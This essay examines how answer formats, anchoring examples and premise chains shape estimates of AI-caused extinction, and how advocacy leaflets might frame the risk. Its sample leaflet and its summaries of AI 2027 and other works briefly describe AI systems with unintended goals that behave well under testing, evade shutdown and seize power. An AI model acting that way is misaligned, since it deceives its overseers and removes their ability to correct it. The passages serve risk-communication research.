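*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. Karger recalled that the public's percentages fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, which made him wonder whether he had learned anything from asking the specialists. In the second survey, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 600,000 times lower, making it a third as likely as a given baby becoming president.

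The answer format hardly changed the relative size of the two risks. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in the "1 in X" format. People may therefore have a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any danger is.

### Examples, habits and vague beliefs

The examples may have acted as anchors. Someone who has just read about lightning and the presidency has several very small numbers in mind, and may start from one of them when choosing her own odds. When the institute removed the rarest examples in further work, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. Someone who firmly believed the risk was 1 in 30 million would have no reason to do that.

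Everyday habits could also explain the fall. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people mostly see percentages in cases such as elections, where the chances lie between about 5 and 95 per cent, and odds in cases such as lotteries, where the chances are tiny. So 0.1 per cent sounds very low to somebody used to percentages, while "1 in 1,000" can sound high to somebody thinking of lotteries. Two people who both consider extinction possible but extremely unlikely could then write down very different numbers.

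Research on how people read risks is consistent with this. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20". In an experiment from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the risk of dying from the disease on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The format affected ratings at all five levels of risk, most strongly at 5 per cent. If "1 in 20" sounds more alarming than 5 per cent, people who want to express a small worry as "1 in X" have to choose a smaller probability. But these studies asked people to react to a number they were given, so they can't show how much lower people's own estimates would be in the "1 in X" format.

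Many people may have no settled estimate of the risk. Karger described a podcast in which a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan replied that she had to be an optimist and suggested about 15 per cent. She evidently meant this as a low figure, but it is 15 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from all causes combined.

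AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers raises the same worry, that someone who answers 5 per cent may really mean 0.01 per cent or far less. In the 2023 survey, four versions of the question about extinction or similar outcomes all had medians of 5 or 10 per cent, so the answers didn't depend much on how the question described the outcome or whether it set a time limit. But researchers answered all four versions in percentages, so the similar medians are no evidence that they would give similar answers as "1 in X".

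### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its follow-up can't show how much each contributed. Another commenter on the announcement suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed swapping them between the formats. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 per cent for lightning. Another would answer as "1 in X" after seeing common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

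*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) had already separated the effects of the answer scale and comparison risks for more ordinary hazards. In its three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw other risks for comparison. One experiment presented these on a risk ladder, which lists risks in order of probability. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparisons did not reduce this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates of likelier events less.

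Both the format and the examples therefore probably contributed to the fall in the extinction estimates. The experiments give no reason to think that adding examples would make the answers in the two formats converge.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that staff had been surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their figure for AI would drop from 0.38 per cent to about 1 in 260,000. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new question on either group.

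### Looking for a more accurate format

Nobody can check which of the public's extinction estimates are closer to the truth, but researchers can test answer formats on rare events whose frequency they know. Karger demonstrated this by asking Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate and made it much more accurate, but one example can't show that comparisons help in general.

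Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate forecasts than others. At that point it had forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold. Such results are also hard to apply to AI, because lightning deaths have a long record and AI-caused extinction has none. He suggested working up through harder cases, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where the record still helps but technology may have changed the risk.

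Avital Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described the institute's plans for the next tournament. People tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks about it, and then exaggerate it. The institute was considering asking forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. With either method, people wouldn't have to write a string of zeros, but the comparisons or ranges offered could influence their answers, as low-range buttons apparently did in AI Impacts' polls.

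### What this does to a chain of steps

In a premise chain, the format can affect every step. If a chain has n equally likely steps and a total probability of P, the probability of each step is the nth root of P:

p = P^(1/n)

The table applies this to the public's two median estimates for AI.

| Number of equal steps | Each step, for a total of 2% | Each step, for a total of 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
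| 1 | 2% | 0.0000033% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 52% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 68% | 18% |

With six steps, a combined probability of 2 per cent requires about 52 per cent at each step, which is very close to the 50 per cent people write when they have no idea. Six answers of 50 per cent give the 1.6 per cent that Soares warned about, whether the steps concern AI, an asteroid or an alien invasion. A researcher might mistake this for agreement with the public's direct estimate of 2 per cent, when it results only from the number of steps and people choosing the middle of the scale.

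If people avoid extreme figures and keep all six answers between 30 and 70 per cent, the product of their answers must lie between 0.07 and 12 per cent, whatever the steps describe. To reach 1 in 30 million, they would have to rate every step at about 6 per cent or rate at least one step as extremely unlikely. With five steps at 50 per cent, the sixth would have to be about 1 in 940,000, or 0.0001 per cent, which few people would think to enter as a percentage.

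The layout of the scale could also matter. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts gave conditional probabilities about oesophageal cancer by marking several of them on one line, labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable with the scale, and it seemed to encourage them to arrange their marks in a pleasing pattern. If a survey put six premises on such a line and a reader spaced her marks evenly, at one-seventh, two-sevenths and so on up to six-sevenths, the product would be 0.6 per cent. Swapping the marks around wouldn't change the product, so it wouldn't reflect which premises she thought were more likely.

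Asking for each step as "1 in X" causes a different problem. If X must be a whole number, people can't express a probability between 50 and 100 per cent, such as 65 or 80. Rounding each of Carlsmith's six figures to the nearest 1 in X with a whole number gives 1 in 2, 1 in 1, 1 in 3, 1 in 2, 1 in 3 and 1 in 1. The product is 1 in 36, or 2.8 per cent, a little over half of his 5.1 per cent. People could type "1 in 1.54" for 65 per cent, but hardly anyone thinks of a likely event that way.

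Whole percentages have the opposite weakness, because they can't express a total between 0 and 1 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 has to give a direct estimate of either 0 or 1 per cent. If she rates six steps at 32 per cent each, her multiplied estimate is about 0.1 per cent, which is what she believes. Her direct estimate would be either zero or about ten times her multiplied one, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

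### Why one format is not enough

An experiment on premise chains could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the answer format. In the following example, the direct estimates are the medians from the institute's two surveys, but the ratings of the steps are invented. One researcher uses percentages. People who see no steps estimate 2 per cent, and people who rate six steps at 50 per cent each give answers that multiply to 1.6 per cent, so the researcher concludes that the steps make almost no difference. Another researcher uses "1 in X". People who see no steps answer 1 in 30 million, and people who rate the six steps at 1 in 3 each give answers that multiply to 1 in 729, so this researcher concludes that the steps make the risk look about 41,000 times larger.

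Differences of this kind can come from the steps as well as the scale, because steps can draw attention to what an outcome requires. Vasco Grilo, another reader of the institute's plans, noted that the tournament counted a fall to 5,000 people as extinction, which means the loss of 99.99994 per cent of humanity. He suspected that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99 and 99.99 per cent. Even a 99.99 per cent loss would leave about 800,000 people alive. Grilo guessed that splitting extinction into several questions would produce much lower estimates. If he is right, they would be lower partly because people had understood the question better.

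To separate these effects, an experimenter could randomly assign people to four groups that either see the steps or don't, and answer either in percentages or as "1 in X". Everyone would give a direct estimate. Any examples of rare events would have to be the same in every group or be varied separately, which would require eight groups. The experimenter should also compare the results as ratios, because a fall from 2 to 1 per cent and a fall from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 60 million both halve the estimate, but the second is too small to notice in percentage points. Testing whether the effect of the steps depends on the format takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in a single comparison.

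Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. Someone who had rated six steps at 50 per cent each would learn that this makes the whole chain 1.6 per cent likely, and could then revise the steps, the total or neither. Her revision would help to show which number she believed, if she had given her direct estimate first.

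## Using premise chains in messages to the public

A charity that wants to print a leaflet about AI can't wait for the missing experiment. It has to decide whether to state the danger in one sentence, tell a story about it or number the steps. Here is one short message in five versions, all about the same outcome:

- Bare conclusion: "AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future for good."
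- Causal story: "A company builds an AI system that plans better than any person. Its training has left it with a goal that nobody intended. It behaves well during tests, so banks, power companies and armies come to rely on it. When people finally see what it is doing, they can't switch it off, and humanity has lost control of its future for good."
- Numbered steps: "Humanity could lose control of its future for good if (1) companies build AI systems that plan better than people, (2) some of these systems have goals that nobody intended, (3) people give those systems important jobs without noticing, and (4) people can't take back control once they notice."
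- Numbered steps with the ways each could fail: the same four steps, with the additions "(1) progress could stall, (2) training could produce the goals we want, (3) tests could expose the faulty systems, and (4) people could shut them down in time."
- Pathway list: "AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future for good in any of three ways. A system with goals that nobody intended could seize power. A small group could use obedient systems to rule permanently. Or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they can never take them back."

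Suppose readers of each version estimate how likely AI is to cause this outcome by 2100, by any route. The table shows how their estimates should compare if the effects found in other topics apply to AI.

| Version | Likely estimate, compared with the bare conclusion | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Starting point | Headlines about the danger raised concern slightly | Good: large randomised experiments on AI |
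| Causal story | Higher | A believable cause makes an outcome seem more likely | Good for floods and diplomacy, but only a small pilot on AI |
| Numbered steps | Probably higher | People overestimate joint events, though they may notice that a step could fail | Good for spinners and marbles, none on AI |
| Steps with ways to fail | Lower than for steps alone, otherwise unclear | Naming alternatives makes the outcome seem less likely | Good in medicine, but only a small poll on AI |
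| Pathway list | Slightly higher if the routes seem plausible, lower if they seem far-fetched | A list adds forgotten cases, but strange examples can replace likelier ones | Mixed, and none on AI |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about burdensome details suggested why a story might be more convincing than a general claim. People may have learned to judge a statement by asking whether the speaker is lying. Someone who accuses a neighbour is more likely to be telling the truth if they can give the time and place, but adding times and places to a forecast only makes it less probable.

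Detail can also make a message less believable. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. The stories made the risks feel closer, but a participant could also steer the plot in a direction that made an earlier detail implausible. Similarly, a reader who knows how armies buy software might reject the leaflet's story because a detail seems implausible, but still accept the numbered step, which mentions only "important jobs".

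The pathway list has a different weakness. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that the more often an explanation uses "or", the more likely people are to think the speaker is just guessing, even though each "or" makes the claim more probable.

### Numbers, questions and objections

If the charity prints a probability beside each step, some readers will average the figures. One way to discourage this is to show how many possible futures remain after each step. The figures here are invented:

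| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Futures still on course for catastrophe, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies build the systems | 80% | 80 |
| 2. Some have unintended goals | 50% | 40 |
| 3. People rely on them without noticing | 40% | 16 |
| 4. People can't take back control | 50% | 8 |

The percentages average 55, but the last column ends at 8, so readers can still see the overall probability. They can also see at which step the other 92 futures turn out safely: 20 at the first, 40 at the second, 24 at the third and 8 at the fourth. Counting cases has helped people with some conjunction problems, but nobody seems to have tested it on a premise chain. Counts could also make an opinion look like a statistic, so the leaflet should make clear whose figures these are.

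A printed number may distract readers from the rest of a message. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, an online discussion, Yudkowsky objects to people exchanging their overall probabilities of an AI disaster. One commenter avoids putting numbers in forum posts because about half the replies would then be about the number. Another thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, but mainly complained that people use one figure for several outcomes, such as extinction, a takeover or the loss of everything valuable in the future. A leaflet that prints a total therefore needs to name the outcome and the date.

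A message may also need to explain how worrying the final probability is. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose chain gave a 2.6 per cent risk from misaligned AI, compared this risk in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* to riding in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel, and wanted the world to do much more about the danger. Without the comparison, some readers would take 2.6 per cent to mean they could stop worrying.

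An online version of the leaflet could ask readers to rate the steps themselves. This would show them which step they doubt most, but the product of their ratings would mean little if they answered 50 per cent to every question. Each question would have to repeat its assumption, as in "Suppose companies have built such systems, and some have goals that nobody intended. How likely are people to rely on them without noticing?" If readers gave an overall estimate first, the charity could follow Pinsent's proposal and let them revise their figures after seeing the product.

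The charity must also decide whether to include counterarguments, which may lower estimates, as they seemed to in AI Impacts' first poll. Leaving them out for that reason would hide something readers would want to know. The charity could instead write the steps as questions. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three as open: how hard it is to give AI the goals we intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Questions invite readers to think of reasons on both sides, instead of mostly just agreeing or disagreeing with numbered claims.

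### When the early steps have come true

Carlsmith published his chain in 2021, and by late 2026 its first two steps have largely come true. Companies sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and their revenues give them a strong incentive to build more capable ones.

Replacing his 65 and 80 per cent for these steps with 100 per cent raises the product from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent, even if the other four estimates stay the same. It also rules out the possibilities that nobody could build such systems or would have much reason to, so a reassuring leaflet that still lists them is out of date. Together they accounted for 48 of the 95 percentage points of safety in his 2021 figures.

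A reader who averages the figures could react differently. The average rises from 64 to 73 per cent if the writer keeps the first two steps and marks them as 100 per cent, but falls to 60 per cent if the writer deletes them because they are no longer in doubt. Deleting them could therefore make some readers less worried, even though the danger has become more likely.

The later figures need another look too. Carlsmith's deadline was 2070, so his 2021 estimates had to allow for systems that arrived in the 2060s, with little time left for a disaster. Systems that exist in 2026 have more than 40 years to cause one, which is a reason to raise the estimates for steps 4 and 5. Researchers can also now study real systems to learn how hard it is to make them safe, and their findings could raise or lower the estimate for step 3.

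Successful predictions also make their author more believable. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judged it remarkably accurate up to early 2025, although a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened. The forecast's accuracy is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about the pace of AI, but a weaker reason to trust his judgment about whether people could regain control of a rogue system.

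Readers may also count the steps without considering how likely each one is. The leaflet's chain has four steps, but confirming the first raises the overall probability only from 8 to 10 per cent.

### What the writers of published messages say

The best-known causal story about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the story, AI systems speed up AI research, China steals the leading American company's model, and the race leads both countries to neglect safety. In one ending, AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, the American company slows down and people keep control. The writers built the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they warned that much of it was guesswork.

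In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people something definite to dispute and feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The writers knew that many of their details were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI a particular goal, and Lifland recalled that they thought the one they chose was perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely.

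He also explained why a story made up of the most likely events can mislead. Suppose each month has a 3 per cent chance of an extraordinary event. In any single month, there will probably not be one, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will describe two years without one. Yet the chance of at least one extraordinary event in 24 months is about 52 per cent. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, though any particular surprise is unlikely.

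AI 2027 has two endings partly because its writers worried that a single one would make them seem too confident. The title made them seem too confident about the date. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 before publication, and others on the team expected an even later date. Alexander described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning the team thought events would probably move more slowly. But Lifland found that readers focused on 2027 more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the writers' median.

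Some readers did judge the whole scenario less likely than its parts. A January post on the sceptics' blog The NESS (2026) called the basic elements individually plausible but the scenario unlikely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, went much further. He cited the Linda problem as a warning that people love vivid scenarios and judge their probability badly. He then imagined that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, and multiplied the chances to get about 1 in 26 billion.

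Marcus called 5 per cent per step generous but gave no evidence for it, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure. Eight steps at 50 per cent give 0.4 per cent, and eight at 80 per cent give 17 per cent. His objection was also partly about timing. He doubted that AI agents would be a great help with AI research by the end of 2025, but he noted that a late arrival would delay the rest of the story, which is different from preventing it. AI now does a growing share of that research. His calculation also covers only this story, in which AI replaces us with tame, human-like creatures, and not catastrophe by other routes.

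*Resources for Part II*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book's story isn't a prediction and that any exact path soon becomes very improbable. They argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. That answers Marcus's multiplication of the steps' probabilities, but it doesn't prove that most paths end in extinction, which is what the two sides disagree about.

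The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a condition and a conclusion but leaves out the premises connecting them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises behind it: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The title gives no probability that anyone will build such a system, so a reader who forgets the "if" will hear a stronger claim than the book makes. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't mean the title as complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

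*Are you just pessimistic?* also applies the objection about detail to optimists, treating survival as the outcome with the burdensome details. It compares hopeful stories about AI to stories that all end with eight purple whales, and argues that such a specific ending won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists pathways because people who hear that AI could kill everyone often ask how. In four of the five pathways, someone or something intends to kill: a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. The fifth covers deaths that nobody intended. Because these categories cover every case, readers are less likely to overlook a pathway than with the leaflet's three examples.

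A detailed story can also make a rescue seem too likely. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a step-by-step plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about it, the writers give something like the plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. The chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore only about 4 to 17 per cent, which a reader absorbed in the story might not guess.

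### Persuading people or helping them decide

An advocate who wants people to worry can add causes and vivid detail, while a sceptic can split the same danger into many steps and multiply cautious guesses. Neither has to state anything false, and either may sincerely believe they are correcting a mistake the public is already making.

Fear of a real risk can fall in the same way. UC San Diego's press release on the flea research gives the example of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. About 27 per cent of people carry at least one copy. Telling people that 25 per cent have one copy and 2 per cent have two makes the risk feel less urgent, though the risk is the same. Karmarkar suggests that such figures can help relieve fear, but this is only good for people who were too afraid.

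Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, ask when health authorities may try to persuade people instead of just informing them. They think persuasion is harder to justify when the benefits of an action are uncertain, and easier when the risk is large or one person's choice affects others. AI catastrophe is highly uncertain and potentially enormous, so these considerations conflict. In every case, they want authorities to be open about their reasons and not distort the evidence. They argue that withholding information about a vaccine's well-documented serious side effect would be manipulative, even if the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its harms.

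Oxman and colleagues add that an authority should be confident that most well-informed people would accept its reasons for persuading. A campaign to convince the public that the risk is 50 per cent would fail this test, since Soares's estimates were around 70 per cent and the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent. A campaign for stronger precautions might pass, because even someone who puts the risk at 2.6 per cent can think the world is doing far too little. They were writing about public authorities, and readers expect a book or a campaign group to argue for a side, but a writer can still ask whether the technique would work if readers knew about it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Lifland say openly that they used stories partly because stories are compelling.

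The mental-models approach to risk communication starts from the reader's decisions. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, including any gaps and errors. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) complain in *Our Mental Models Approach* that communicators usually ask technical experts what people should be told. They propose first studying what people already believe and what they need to know for their decisions, then focusing the message on what people need to know but don't. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, justifies this extra work on the grounds that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who apply the approach to climate change, also want communicators to test their messages before relying on them.

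Interviews about AI might show that people picture an angry robot and have never considered that a system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards. A voter judging a law on independent testing needs to understand that possibility, but may not need to know whether the total risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

The best argument for numbering the steps, even if they distort the estimate, is that they help readers see what the risk depends on. Suppose the charity believes the risk is 8 per cent. One reader sees only the conclusion and says 8 by chance, while another reads the four steps and says 20. The second reader's estimate is worse, but she can see that better tests would make step 3 less likely and that an international ban would make step 1 less likely. If a company discovers that its system has been hiding its goals, she knows which steps the news affects. She can also say which step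 she disagrees with.

Yudkowsky suggested that people compare the minimum policies they think would prevent extinction, not their probabilities. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recalled a fruitless argument about the value of free speech in which the two people quickly agreed once they discussed specific rules for social media. Breaking the risk into steps suits this kind of conversation. But the probability still matters when precautions require large sacrifices. Someone deciding whether to delay new medicines by ten years to make AI safer could reasonably choose differently at a probability of 8 per cent than at 20 per cent.

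### An experiment with the five versions

To measure the effect of each version of the leaflet, a researcher could randomly assign people to read one of the five. The texts should be about equally long, so the bare conclusion would need extra sentences about AI that are unrelated to danger. Comparing the story with the numbered steps would be the best test of the format, because both describe the same four events.

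Half the participants would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". Within each half, some would give their overall estimate before rating the four steps and others afterwards. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 groups. Participants who rate the steps first will have seen them before giving an overall estimate, even if their leaflet contained only the conclusion. The comparison between leaflets must therefore use only those who give their overall estimate first. Comparing them with the other participants would show whether rating the steps first changes the overall estimate.

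Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, about the size of the rise among Hill's search planners. If the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers around the average, is 25 points, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Filling all 20 groups would take about 21,800 people. A cheaper study could begin with about 5,450 people, enough to fill the five groups that answer in percentages and give the total first.

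That figure allows for only one comparison. The chance of at least one false alarm grows if the researcher plans four: story against bare conclusion, steps against story, steps with the ways to fail against steps without them, and pathway list against bare conclusion. Dividing the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among the four raises the requirement to about 1,550 people per group, or 7,750 in total, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. The "1 in X" groups need a separate calculation, because the researcher would compare their answers as ratios.

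A group that reads nothing about AI would be worth adding. Hou and colleagues included their articles on catastrophic risk partly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions. Without a similar check, five equal averages could mean either that the leaflet's form makes no difference or that people take little notice of leaflets.

The researcher should also test understanding by asking participants, a week later, which step a law requiring testing would make less likely, or which steps a newly reported incident affects. If people who read the numbered steps answer these questions better but give overall estimates further from the product of their own step ratings, the charity can weigh the gain in understanding against the loss of consistency.
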